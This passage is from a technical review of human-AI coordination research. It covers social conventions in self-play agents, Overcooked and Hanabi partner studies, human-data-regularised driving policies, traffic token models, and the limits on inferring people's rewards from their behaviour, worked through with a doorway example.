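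Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, showed groups settling on different conventions in simulated traffic. They trained ten agents to cross a grid to reach their goals, and repeated the training several times with the same rewards. Some runs ended with all the agents driving on one side of the road, and some with all of them on the other. Agents did well with the partners they had trained with and worse with agents from a run that had settled on the other side.

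Their remedy was to reward the agent during training for matching a small number of recorded actions from the group it would later join. There were too few recordings to teach an agent to drive by imitation, but enough to choose between conventions, because self-play had already narrowed the possibilities to a few equilibria. At the office door, a newcomer who thinks both conventions equally likely and sees one person leave without waiting can be 87% sure that leavers go first, and 98% sure after a second such observation.

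That inference depends on the group having settled on an equilibrium. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention without this assumption. Two policies belong to the same convention if they do nearly as well together as the worse of them does with a copy of itself, and to different conventions if they do clearly worse than that. Two conventions can be equally good and still incompatible. A later version of *ConventionPlay* lets one policy belong to several conventions, since an adaptable agent can follow whichever one its partner uses.

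The view also explains why the identical altruists trained by McKee and colleagues split into workers and collectors, which the reward view could not explain. If each agent's best response depends on what the others are doing, identical agents can settle into different roles, and chance events in training determine which agent takes which role. But a convention can't explain why two people in the same group and role behave differently.

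### Cooks who had only met themselves

In 2019 Carroll and colleagues showed how much an unfamiliar partner can hurt performance in the video game Overcooked. They trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of agents, so neither kind ever played with a human. They also trained a model to imitate human play, using about 16 recorded games per kitchen, and trained a further agent to cook with that model. A second imitation model, trained on different recordings, served as the test partner.

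The self-play agents did very well with each other, but when paired with the test partner they struggled to match even an agent that just imitated people. The players share a score, so different rewards can't explain the drop. Part of the drop comes from the test partner being a worse cook. Carroll and colleagues checked this by training another agent directly with that partner. Together they scored less than two self-play agents did, but far more than a self-play agent did with the same partner.

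In the ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents acted as if everyone would move clockwise during some parts of the task and anticlockwise during others. People had no such preference, so the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while their partner filled the bottom one.

The drop was smaller when 60 real people took the clone's place. The agent trained with the human model outperformed the others in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them, which the clone couldn't do. That would fit the convention view, since people can learn a new convention without changing what they want.

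Another explanation is that the clone is erratic, so training with it prepares an agent for more situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the population-trained agents should also have been more robust, but they failed in the same way. They accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

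### Conventions that people teach each other

Carroll's experiment paired flexible people with agents that had rigid habits. The clearest measurements of conventions among people come from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Fukushima and Puphal calculated the exact chance that each card played would fail, given only what the rules guarantee about the hints. In 425 recorded games, people failed 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. For agents trained to read hints literally, the difference was under 2 points.

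People gained most from hints that point to a card other than the ones they name. After such hints about colour, players failed 61 points less often than the literal reading predicts, compared with 14 points for the agents that relied most on conventions. Those agents scored higher than the people overall (24.2 against 18.5 on average), so skill doesn't explain the people's larger gain. Depth of reasoning alone didn't explain it either. The players come from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so they are not typical of people who play Hanabi at home. Even without a special convention, a partner who only gives hints about playable cards would produce some gap between the actual failure rate and the literal prediction.

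This community writes its conventions down, so an outsider can read them. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), AI models wrote programs to play the game. When the researchers gave the model Claude Fable a description of the community's basic conventions, its program averaged 20.25 points with a bot that follows them, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores when paired with itself. The description changed how the program coordinated, but not the goal of the game.

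### Thirty minutes of human driving

Driving is a harder case, because people on the road don't share a score. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how much human data a self-play driver needs in order to fit in with human traffic. They call their method spiced self-play, and it has two stages:

1. Take recordings of a person driving, from 10 minutes to 30 hours in all, and clone a policy $\tau$ from them. Then freeze it.
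2. Train a new policy $\pi$ by self-play. A driver receives +1 for reaching its goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and nothing else. Add a penalty for straying from the clone.

For each situation $o$ that the new policy gets into, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\ln\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}$$

with $\lambda = 0.075$. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two policies agree. If the clone goes through a door 15% of the time, a policy that goes 96% of the time has a divergence of 2.3. When two conventions earn the same reward, even a small penalty is enough to favour one of them.

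Cornelisse and colleagues trained each policy on 20 billion simulated steps, about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They then had it drive one car in each of 10,000 held-out scenes from Waymo's recordings, while the other road users followed their recorded paths. They counted a collision as the policy's fault if its car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

| Policy | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
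|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation model | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation model | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, to less than half the rate of a model that had imitated 52 days of driving. The collisions were also milder. In a spiced policy's at-fault collisions, 2% changed its speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for the plain self-play policy. But the spiced policy left the road more often, so the share of scenes it completed without either failure hardly changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%.

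Conventions explain only part of this. Plain self-play did worse among human recordings than among its own copies, as the convention view predicts, and the human data nearly closed that gap. But the human data also reduced collisions between copies of the same policy, from 1.0% to 0.2%. Switching from one good convention to another wouldn't do that, so the clone must have made the policy more careful in general.

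The largest visible change was in pace. Drivers trained by self-play alone finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, while "spiced" drivers, whose training also used human data, took 6.4. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the faster pace to the training method, which gives later rewards less weight and so favours arriving as soon as possible, whereas a human driver only wants to arrive on time. The human data therefore corrected a difference in goals as well as any difference in convention.

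The recorded road users also never react, so the test measures whether the policy fits around what people did, not whether people would cooperate with it. Policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly against the recordings did best on this test, with at-fault collision rates of 0.2% to 0.3%, but they did worse than spiced policies when each policy drove among copies of itself.

In a harder test, on the 200 scenes where the most paths crossed, 30 minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions with recorded cars from 4.9% to 2.6%, about level with the imitation model's 2.7%. When the other cars could react, following simple rules for keeping their distance, the rate fell only from 3.8% to 2.8%. Rule-following cars don't have human habits, so this test may understate how much the human data would help among people.

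### Self-play drivers in unfamiliar traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, May 2026) varied the traffic instead of the training. Its benchmark tests each driving policy in several kinds of traffic and includes 1,000 recorded scenes with a lot of interaction. A self-play policy with a simple reward caused a collision in 0.5% of scenes when the other cars ran the same policy. The rate was 4.0% among rule-following cars, 4.6% among cars run by an imitation model, and 21.2% among replayed recordings of human drivers.

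Some of the last figure again reflects traffic that can't get out of the way. A rule-based planner also did worse among the replayed drivers, but its rate rose only from 0.9% to 3.1%. The self-play policy had evidently come to rely on how its own copies behave. (Its rates aren't comparable with those of Cornelisse and colleagues, partly because this benchmark blames the policy for any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist.)

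But relying on familiar partners isn't quite the same as having a convention. The unfamiliar traffic differed from the training traffic in skill and style as well as in the equilibrium it followed. A cleaner test would keep the reward and the training method the same and change only the random starting point, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), five policies from separate training runs drove as well with each other as with copies of themselves, so separate runs don't always lead to incompatible conventions. The training method, which Cornelisse and colleagues describe as regularised self-play, may have kept all five to the same habits.

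### Writing a convention into the reward

An engineer who knows a convention can add it to the reward function, for example as a penalty for entering a room before someone has left it. On this reply, people in the two offices do want different things, because each group wants, among other things, to follow its own office's customs. Gigaflow's many-term reward shows that engineers can achieve a lot by adding terms. Distelzweig and colleagues also added terms, for comfort and lane-keeping, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic grew. None of those terms concerned who should give way, so this is only weak evidence against the reply.

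Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, tested a more direct version. They rewarded a self-play driver for each action in proportion to $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a model that imitates human drivers. In principle this reward covers every human convention at once. On a test of realism it made almost no difference, scoring 0.69 compared with 0.70 for the ordinary reward. A KL penalty raised the score to 0.73. The two are closely related, because

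$$-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + H(\pi)$$

The first term on the right is the expected human-likeness reward. The second, $H(\pi)$, is the entropy of the policy, which is higher when its choices are more varied. Without this term, the driver tends to choose the single most typical action, whereas real drivers' choices vary.

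The reward view can be consistent with this result, because a Boltzmann agent varies its choices anyway. In a single decision with $\beta = 1$, an agent whose only reward is $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$ copies the human policy exactly, since $\exp(\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. But such a reward explains little, because it is the recorded behaviour in another notation, and nobody could have written it down before seeing which convention the group had.

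At the office door, the richer reward would give people leaving a bonus for going first in one office and for waiting in the other, without explaining why the bonuses differ. On the convention view, the costs $d$ and $c$ are the same in both offices, and each office keeps its habit because people there expect it, whatever accident started it. If management put up a notice reversing the rule, and everyone believed that everyone else would follow it, the habit would reverse the same day. To explain that change on the reward view, everybody's wants would have to have reversed too.

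Some people come to value a custom for its own sake. Someone about to enter a room she knows is empty has $p = 0$, because nobody is coming out. If she follows the convention only to avoid collisions, she should go 98% of the time. If she regularly waits anyway, a reward term for the custom describes her correctly.

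## The view that behaviour can be predicted without inferring rewards

On this view, a robot can work well with people if it predicts them accurately or adapts to them quickly, without inferring the reasons for their behaviour. For example, someone who waits outside an empty room may value the custom of waiting, or may not have noticed that the room is empty. A robot that has to use the same door only needs to know that the person will wait.

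The doorway example supports this view. A robot that loses 2 units by waiting and 6 in a collision gains $2 - 6q$ on average by going, where $q$ is the probability that the human goes. What the human loses by waiting, her altruism and her beliefs affect the robot's best choice only through $q$. In the example, $q$ is 12% for the hurried altruist, the unhurried selfish person and the hurried selfish person who is certain that the robot will go. The robot should go in all three cases, gaining about 1.3 units on average, so finding out which person it faces would not change its decision.

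Predictions are also easier to check than inferred rewards, because researchers can compare a predicted 12% with how often people actually go but can't observe a person's reward function. Inferring a reward also requires a theory of how people choose, and a wrong theory can produce a wrong reward. Methods that infer no rewards avoid this error. When Tian and colleagues changed the assumed depth of reasoning, drivers in the through lane seemed to want different things.

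### Copying recorded behaviour

The simplest such method is behaviour cloning, which learns a policy from recorded states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ by minimising

$$-\sum_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

If the same situation keeps recurring, the simplest way to predict behaviour is to use the observed frequency. The driver who waited at 30 of her 100 merges has a predicted 30% chance of waiting at the next one. Maximum entropy IRL produced the same 30%, but it inferred reward weights first. Real situations are never quite the same, so researchers use a neural network, which can generalise from similar ones.

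Researchers who use Overcooked often use clones in place of people. Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), recorded five games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained two clones, each on a different half of the data, and used one as a training partner for an agent and the other as a test partner.

An imitation model is trained only on situations that people got into. If the car it is driving drifts slightly out of its lane, the model has few examples of what people do there, so its next action is less reliable and the car may drift further. This may be why the imitation models that Cornelisse and colleagues tested needed so much more than 30 minutes of data to stay on the road.

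### Traffic as a language

Current traffic models apply the same idea on a larger scale. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) compares them to language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In traffic, a token is a short piece of movement:

1. Cut every recorded path into short fragments, and replace each with the nearest one in a fixed vocabulary. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) uses 2,048 fragments of half a second each.
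2. Train a network to predict every road user's next fragment from the map and from what everyone has done so far.
3. To simulate traffic, draw a fragment for each road user, move them all, and repeat. Eight seconds of traffic takes 16 rounds.

*Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) writes the probability of everyone's next tokens $C_t$ as

$$\pi(C_t \mid S_{<t}, M) = \prod_j \pi(c_{t,j} \mid S_{<t}, M)$$

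where $M$ is the map, $S_{<t}$ is everything that has happened so far and $c_{t,j}$ is the next token of road user $j$. The product means that road users choose independently within a round, like the human and the robot who reach the door together, and react to each other in the next round. Another model, Trajeglish, puts them in order within each round, so that later ones can respond to earlier ones.

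No part of the formula represents a want, a belief or a convention, but the model's predictions can still reflect the effects of all three. A driver who has already closed two gaps may be likely to close a third, because she is in a hurry or because everyone in her city drives that way. If the recordings contain this pattern, the network can learn it without being given the cause.

Waymo runs the main benchmark for such models. According to *ECoSim* (2026), a model simulates up to 128 road users for eight seconds, 32 times per scene. The score depends on how probable the recorded traffic is under those simulations, judged by nine measures of movement, interaction and position on the road. The token model *SMART* (2024) scored 0.759 with 7 million parameters and 0.761 with 101 million. It took less than 10 milliseconds per step on average, which is fast enough to run live.

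Token models and other imitation models dominate the top of the 2025 leaderboard, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). That paper's own model scored lower, at 0.715, but it lets engineers steer the simulated drivers by setting reward levels, which the leading models don't. Without such settings, an engineer can't easily make the drivers unusually impatient to test a robot car among them.

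### Training with many partners

The second approach leaves out the separate model of people and trains the robot directly with many partners. If the pool contains $K$ partner policies $\pi_k$, and $J(\pi, \pi_k)$ is the total reward that the robot's policy $\pi$ earns with partner $k$, training looks for

$$\max_\pi \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi, \pi_k)$$

The robot doesn't know which kind of partner it has, so a policy with a memory does best. Suppose half the partners at the doorway go 73% of the time and the other half go 12% of the time. At the first meeting, the chance that the partner goes is about 43%, which is above one third, so the robot should wait. If the partner also waits, she is probably one of the cautious ones, and the chance that she goes next time falls to 26%, so the robot should then go. Training can produce the rule "wait first, then go if she waited" by trial and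 error, without estimating anyone's $d$ or $L$.

Strouse and colleagues called their version of this Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents by self-play, starting each from different random settings so that they would arrive at different conventions. They kept three copies of each agent: one from before training, one from when it earned half its final score, and one from the end. The earlier copies stood in for less skilled cooks. A new agent then trained with all 96 copies, none of which learned any further.

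Training with the unskilled copies mattered most. With the human clone as partner, the new agent's team delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. With a partner that acted at random, the same change in training reduced deliveries from 8.6 to 1.0.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games online. People preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner, and teams with it scored higher than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a human clone. Carroll and colleagues had conceded that a wide enough range of training situations might make up for a lack of human data, and in this experiment it more than did.

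The method still relies on a reward function, the game's score. Strouse and colleagues acknowledged that it may produce poor partners if people have aims other than the score, a problem that hidden-utility self-play tries to address. They also warned that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool of training partners.

### Writing partners directly

Researchers can get more variety from a small pool of training partners by specifying how the partners should differ. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe different styles of play, such as a cook who focuses on putting onions in pots, and then write a program for each. In Overcooked, agents trained with only one or two styles failed completely with at least one unfamiliar partner. With three or more, their worst results improved sharply.

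Teiletche and colleagues also turned the same descriptions into reward functions and trained a partner on each. In ratings by the same language model that wrote the programs, the programs behaved as described 66% of the time, compared with 43% for the partners trained on rewards. Agents trained with the programs also did better in all four games tested. It can be hard to write a reward that produces a behaviour even when you know exactly what behaviour you want, as the Tartu drivers who swung around the stop line showed. All the test partners were scripts, though, and no people took part.

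Language models can also write the adaptable agent. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, they wrote programs for a harder version of Overcooked, and could test each program only with a copy of itself. In one kitchen where partners have to settle on a convention during the game, ordinary self-play agents scored 145 with themselves and −81 with agents from other training runs. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with themselves and 172 with other programs. The programs needed neither a pool of partners nor an estimate of anyone's reward, but in this kitchen they were paired only with other programs.

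### Learning a partner's habits

A Fictitious Co-Play agent learns one policy for everyone and has to recognise its partner during play. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) instead gave an agent a record of its earlier games with the same partner. They trained a separate teammate for each of 36 partners, 21 of which had hidden rewards, while the rest were trained to differ from one another. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then learned to predict what the teammate trained for a given partner would do, based on five recorded games and the current situation.

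The agent starts with an empty record for each new partner. Each finished game enters the record and replaces the oldest one, while the network stays the same. The agent therefore adapts mainly between games and can't use the record to correct a misjudgement partway through one.

Across five kitchens with unfamiliar simulated partners, the agent averaged 69 points, compared with 56 for the next best method. Its scores rose over about the first 15 games. When Wang and colleagues suddenly replaced its partner, the agent took one to six games to recover. In the ring-shaped kitchen, its score rose from 34 with one game in its record to 41 with five, then fell to 36 with seven, perhaps because the older games were out of date.

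Thirty-six people also played in that kitchen, eight games in a row with each of four agents. Half of them chose the transformer as the best partner. The average scores there were:

| Agent | With simulated partners | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination transformer | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| Agent trained with a pool of dissimilar partners | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| Clone of the specially trained teammates | 26.2 | 51.0 |

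The first three agents performed about equally well with simulated partners, but with people the transformer was well ahead and hidden-utility self-play came last. Results with simulated partners are evidently a poor guide to which agent will work well with people. The transformer's success shows that engineers can use rewards to create variety in training and then leave them out of the finished agent. It doesn't show that rewards are useless, because hidden rewards produced most of the transformer's training partners.

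Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to make adaptation within a game easier by splitting the agent into two levels. The upper level picks one of five or six "skills" based on what is happening in the game, and the lower level turns that skill into moves. The agent trained with 16 self-play partners. The partners varied because training rewarded them for acting differently from each other and because some were only partly trained copies.

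Without further incentives, all the skills tend to become the same. Ahmad and colleagues therefore added a bonus for each state $s$ that the agent reaches:

$$b(s) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s^+ \in P} \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(s, s^+)/\kappa)}{\sum_{s'} \exp(\text{sim}(s, s')/\kappa)}$$

Here $P$ is a set of states reached using the same skill with various partners, and the sum in the denominator also includes states from other skills. The function "sim" measures how similarly the network represents two states, and the constant $\kappa$ sets how sharply the bonus distinguishes more similar states from less similar ones. The bonus is high when the network represents a skill's states similarly across partners and differently from the states of other skills.

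The agent beat Fictitious Co-Play in all five kitchens, with unfamiliar simulated partners and with a model trained to imitate human play. In the human trial, 25 people signed up and 19 finished. Their teams scored higher in every kitchen with this agent than with an earlier two-level agent, for example 118 to 80 in the most cramped kitchen.

The printed scores from the human trial amount to gains of 30% to 75%, but the text reports 22% to 47%. The same three researchers also published *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026). It describes a different method and a trial with 24 participants, but gives the same ten average scores, rounded to whole numbers. At least one set of results is probably misreported, so neither trial is good evidence about people.

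### New partners in new kitchens

The agents trained with varied partners had all practised in the kitchens where they were tested, but a household robot will meet new people in homes it has never seen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, therefore varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained self-play partners across randomly generated kitchens and saved copies of six of them from early, middle and late in training. They then trained a new agent with those copies across the same range of kitchens.

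Seventy-three people each played one game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens. The new agent's teams scored highest, although it had never seen either kitchen and four of the other five agents had trained there. People also rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. Its training partners were no more varied than the others'. On a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, they averaged 0.30, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.43 for the most varied pool, so the range of kitchens it trained in must have contributed much of the benefit.

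Zhang and colleagues also rewarded the agent during training for predicting the next state of the game. That state depends on what the partner does, so predicting it well requires predicting her moves. Removing this part of the training lowered scores with unfamiliar agents. To test what the agent had learned, Zhang and colleagues compared the partner's position in each predicted state with her actual move (up, down, left, right or staying put). The predictions were better than chance for both simulated partners and people, and more accurate for people whose teams scored well.

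Doing better than chance is a low bar here. Strouse and colleagues found that people in Overcooked rarely move, so if chance means being right one time in five, a model that always predicted "stay" might beat it too. The agent had also been trained to predict the next state, so the test doesn't show that agents develop this ability without such training.

In a second, more informative test, a simple classifier could identify from the agent's internal activity whether its partner was an early, middle or late copy, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The agent also adjusted its behaviour to the partner's skill. In one situation it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled, but went to fill a different pot if the partner was not, to make sure that at least one soup got cooked. So an agent can form a rough picture of its partner without using anyone's reward function.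 Zhang and colleagues found that this picture covers general skill rather than what a particular partner intends to do.

### When the robot starts to act differently

People's behaviour depends on what the robot does, and recordings show only how they responded to past robots and drivers. For example, after engineers armour the doorway robot, the hurried altruist goes 73% of the time instead of 12%, but a robot that had only counted how often such people went before the change would still predict 12%.

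The predictor could soon correct itself. If it starts by treating the two rates as equally likely, seeing the altruist go twice makes the higher rate about 38 times as likely as the lower. This is a reasonable defence where mistakes do little harm, as in a game of Overcooked, but in traffic the first two wrong predictions may each cause a crash.

*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tested how well traffic models cope when a robot car departs from the recorded drive. Replayed recordings, which can't react, led to many collisions, and every learned model had far fewer. But the models that best matched recorded traffic did not always react best. One was more realistic than *SMART* but slightly worse at avoiding danger. In *AutoWorld* (2026), separate planning software drove one car among simulated traffic. That car collided with others in 10% to 13% of cases, compared with 35% to 38% when an older model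 simulated the traffic.

These tests measure whether simulated drivers avoid crashes, not whether they respond as people would. A simulated driver that always brakes would do well, but a robot car trained with it would learn that it can cut in anywhere.

The Overcooked agents have a related problem. Their training partners react to events in the kitchen but never learn from one game to the next, as people do. At the doorway, an unhurried selfish person who learns that the robot always waits will go 73% of the time. The robot's prediction of 73% is then correct, and waiting is its best response, so it loses 2 units at every meeting. If she had learned that the robot always goes, she would go less than 1% of the time and the robot would lose almost nothing. (Whether anyone would want such a pushy robot is another matter.)

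The robot would never discover this alternative from accurate prediction alone. It could occasionally try going, but she would still expect it to wait, and 73% of those trials would end in a collision.

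## Whether demonstrations can separate rewards from other causes

Knowing why people go or wait helps a robot that is about to change its behaviour, because a hurried altruist and an unhurried selfish person will react differently to the change. But the robot may be unable to learn the reason by watching them. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out, and in general behaviour alone is not enough to do so. How much this matters depends on which other explanations fit the same data, and on whether a new situation would rule them out.

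### Rewards that predict the same behaviour

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. If we add 10 to every reward a person receives, she ranks her options exactly as before.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change with the same effect. Choose any function $\phi$ that gives each state a number, and replace the reward $r(s,a)$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

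where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The agent gains $\phi$ when it enters a state and gives it back when it leaves.

Suppose a woman walks from a lobby through a doorway to her office, with $\gamma = 1$. An observer assumes that she gets 5 extra units of reward for stepping into the doorway and loses 5 for stepping out. These extras cancel by the time she reaches her desk, whatever route she takes and however long it takes her. In the Boltzmann formula, shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\phi(s)$, so the probabilities stay the same. The observer therefore can't tell from her behaviour in this building whether she receives the extra rewards.

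The mistake shows only when the building changes. Suppose the landlord installs a moving walkway that carries her straight to her desk as soon as she steps towards the doorway. Under the shaped reward, she would gain 5 units and never lose them, so the observer would expect her to ride it all day.

Watching people in several environments therefore helps. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, showed that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward, which environments with different dynamics can reduce. With only five pieces of each kind of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because each one implies that the person preferred that path to many others. With unlimited feedback, asking people to compare two paths worked best, because the comparisons can include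 paths that nobody would choose.

Demonstrations cannot reveal some reward weights because changing them does not change what a person does. For example, the simulated drivers in Tartu stayed on the road equally well whether their weight on doing so was 0.3 or 0.9.

### Separating what people want from how they choose

New environments can't resolve every ambiguity. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns what the person wants into actions, and includes all their biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits any behaviour if we can choose any planner. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

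A natural reply is that such a planner is contrived and we should prefer a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that simplicity doesn't help. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and considered three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

- She wants nothing, and acts out of fixed habit.
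- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these needs only a description of her behaviour and a few more lines of code, so it is about as short as any explanation could be. A sensible explanation has to include more, such as how far an irrelevant number will shift the price she offers for chocolate, and why it shifts the price she offers for wine by less. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the sensible explanation longer, though they conjecture this step rather than prove it.

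Preferring simple explanations also doesn't help distinguish a reward function from its opposite. A person at the doorway might enjoy delays and collisions, wish the robot harm, and reliably choose what she likes less. Compared with the hurried altruist, her wants reverse the sign of $D$ and her way of choosing reverses the sign of $\beta$. The product $\beta D$ is therefore the same, and the two behave identically at every doorway with every robot. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that whatever a robot does, some reward function compatible with the person's behavior gives the robot at least half the maximum possible regret.

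This is no cause for alarm, because nobody infers rewards from behaviour alone. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption. We can reasonably ask how much we have to assume, and whether what we assume is true of people.

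What a model of noisy choice predicts depends heavily on the form of the noise. In the general version of the quantal response equilibrium, each player judges every action by its payoff plus a random error. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that this version can fit any pattern of behaviour in any one-shot game, even under strong restrictions on the errors. The Boltzmann formula makes definite predictions only because it assumes a particular distribution of errors.

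A weaker assumption can still rule out some rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible total reward. They keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within her limit. Adding demonstrators never enlarges this set, and it shrinks if a fairly good demonstrator visits enough new situations. But somebody has to state the limits, and one that is too strict may exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues also assume that all the demonstrators share one reward function, so their method can't show that people differ in what they want.

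### What an equilibrium reveals

Rewards are further obscured when there are several agents, because each agent's reward may depend on actions that the others never take. The feasible reward set contains every set of reward functions under which the observed policies form an equilibrium. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) uses the game Stag Hunt to show how large this set can be. If both players always hunt the stag, an observer learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts the stag. The payoffs when the other player hunts hare could be anything. Some compatible rewards describe a quite different game, in which the players do best by choosing opposite actions.

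Conventions hide rewards in the same way, and the more consistently a group follows one, the less its behaviour shows about what its members want. Suppose that at some doorway the human always goes first and the robot always waits. We learn only that the human doesn't prefer waiting to walking through an open door. We can't tell how much she minds collisions or cares about the robot, since neither comes up when the robot always waits.

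Occasional mistakes help the observer because people then take every action some of the time. But Freihaut and Ramponi found that even under a quantal response equilibrium, which models such mistakes, behaviour determines only an agent's average reward for each action, weighted by what the others are likely to do. At the doorway, a person's reward function has four entries, one for each combination of actions, while her behaviour gives a single number, how often she goes. An observer could therefore mistake the person who doesn't mind collisions for one who does until the robot changed its behaviour.

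*Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) had already noted that infinitely many games are compatible with the same equilibrium. It found that learning rewards without accounting for this ambiguity led to undesirable behaviour when the agents met new players.

Researchers can learn more about rewards from demonstrations in games with more structure. Freihaut and Ramponi proved that rewards in zero-sum games are identifiable up to a constant if each reward is the sum of two parts, one depending on the first player's action and the other on the second's. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions for identifying rewards in competitive Markov games, and a method that returns the whole set of feasible rewards when those conditions fail. However, merging cars and people in corridors are not in pure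 competition. For games in which rewards can be related in any way, the method *MA-UITD* (October 2026) looks for rewards that make the demonstrated actions more likely than the alternatives, without trying to recover the true rewards.

### The doorway worked backwards

So far the doorway example has started from what a person wants and calculated how often she goes. An observer has to work in the other direction. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the Boltzmann formula into

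$$\ln\frac{P(\text{go})}{1-P(\text{go})} = \beta\,\big(d - p\,(c + L c_R)\big)$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$, the robot goes half the time, each side loses 6 units in a collision, and an observer sees a person go 12% of the time. The left side is then −2. The unhurried selfish person fits this value, because $1 - 0.5 \times 6 = -2$, and so does the hurried altruist, because $4 - 0.5 \times 12 = -2$. More observations of the same person with the same robot would only make the observer more certain of the 12%.

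Changing the robot's behaviour separates these two people. If the robot goes only 10% of the time and both know it, the unhurried selfish person goes 60% of the time and the hurried altruist goes 94% of the time. In general, a person's log-odds of going form a straight line when plotted against $p$. The line's height at $p = 0$ shows how much she minds waiting, and its slope shows how much she minds a collision, for whatever reason.

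Another candidate is a selfish person in a hurry who especially dreads collisions, with $d = 4$ and $c = 12$. She has the same line as the hurried altruist, so the two behave alike whatever the robot does. Both weigh a total loss of 12 from a collision, but the altruist's total is made up of 6 for herself and 6 for the robot. To tell them apart, we have to change what the robot stands to lose. If engineers armour the robot so that $c_R = 0$, the altruist goes 73% of the time and the selfish person still goes 12% of the time.

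The same two tests can also reveal a mistaken belief. The hurried selfish person who is convinced the robot will always go also goes 12% of the time. If neither test changes this belief, her behaviour stays the same.

| Person | Robot goes 50% of the time | Robot goes 10% | Armoured robot goes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, selfish ($d=1$, $c=6$) | 12% | 60% | 12% |
| Hurried, altruistic ($d=4$, $c=6$, $L=1$) | 12% | 94% | 73% |
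| Hurried, selfish, dreads collisions ($d=4$, $c=12$) | 12% | 94% | 12% |
| Hurried, selfish, sure the robot will go ($d=4$, $c=6$) | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Opposite of the hurried altruist in wants and choices | 12% | 94% | 73% |

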